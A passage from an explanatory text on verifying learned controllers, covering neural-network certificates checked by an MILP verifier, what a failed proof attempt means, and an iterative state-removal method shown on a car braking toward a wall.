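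For a complicated system, the certificate can be a neural network. A training algorithm adjusts it on sampled states, and a verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions. If the verifier finds one, the algorithm adds that state to the training data and the process repeats. If the policy, the environment and the certificate are all piecewise-linear, checking a barrier or ranking function is an MILP problem with a single step, so the verifier doesn't have to explore a tree of possible futures. But the check has to cover a whole region of states, including many that the system may never reach. For a supermartingale, the verifier also has to bound an average over the random outcomes, which is harder if the noise is continuous.

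### When no proof turns up

If a tool fails to find an invariant or a certificate, the property may still hold. The solver may have run out of time, or the template may have had the wrong form. Every safe system has at least one suitable invariant, the set of its reachable states, but this set may be too complicated to describe with the inequalities that the tool supports. Some failures are unavoidable because unbounded safety is undecidable in general.

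A failed candidate can still be useful if the solver returns a state from which a step leads out of the set. The engineer can run a bounded check to see whether the system can reach that state. If it can, the candidate has to grow to include the next state, provided the next state is safe. If the check doesn't reach the original state, the engineer can try removing it from the candidate.

For the car, this removal gives the right answer without any insight into braking. It starts with all states with d ≥ 1 and a speed of at most 3. The first round removes the states from which the car hits the wall at the next step, and each later round removes the states that lead to a removed state. At speed 3, the first round removes distances up to 3 metres, the second up to 5 and the third up to 6, which is the stopping distance. A fourth round removes nothing, so the remaining states form the largest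 invariant within the safe states. They include the initial state, 10 metres away at speed 3, which proves that the car is safe. If the car had started 6 metres away, the third round would have removed its initial state, and the removed states would have contained a path from there to the wall.
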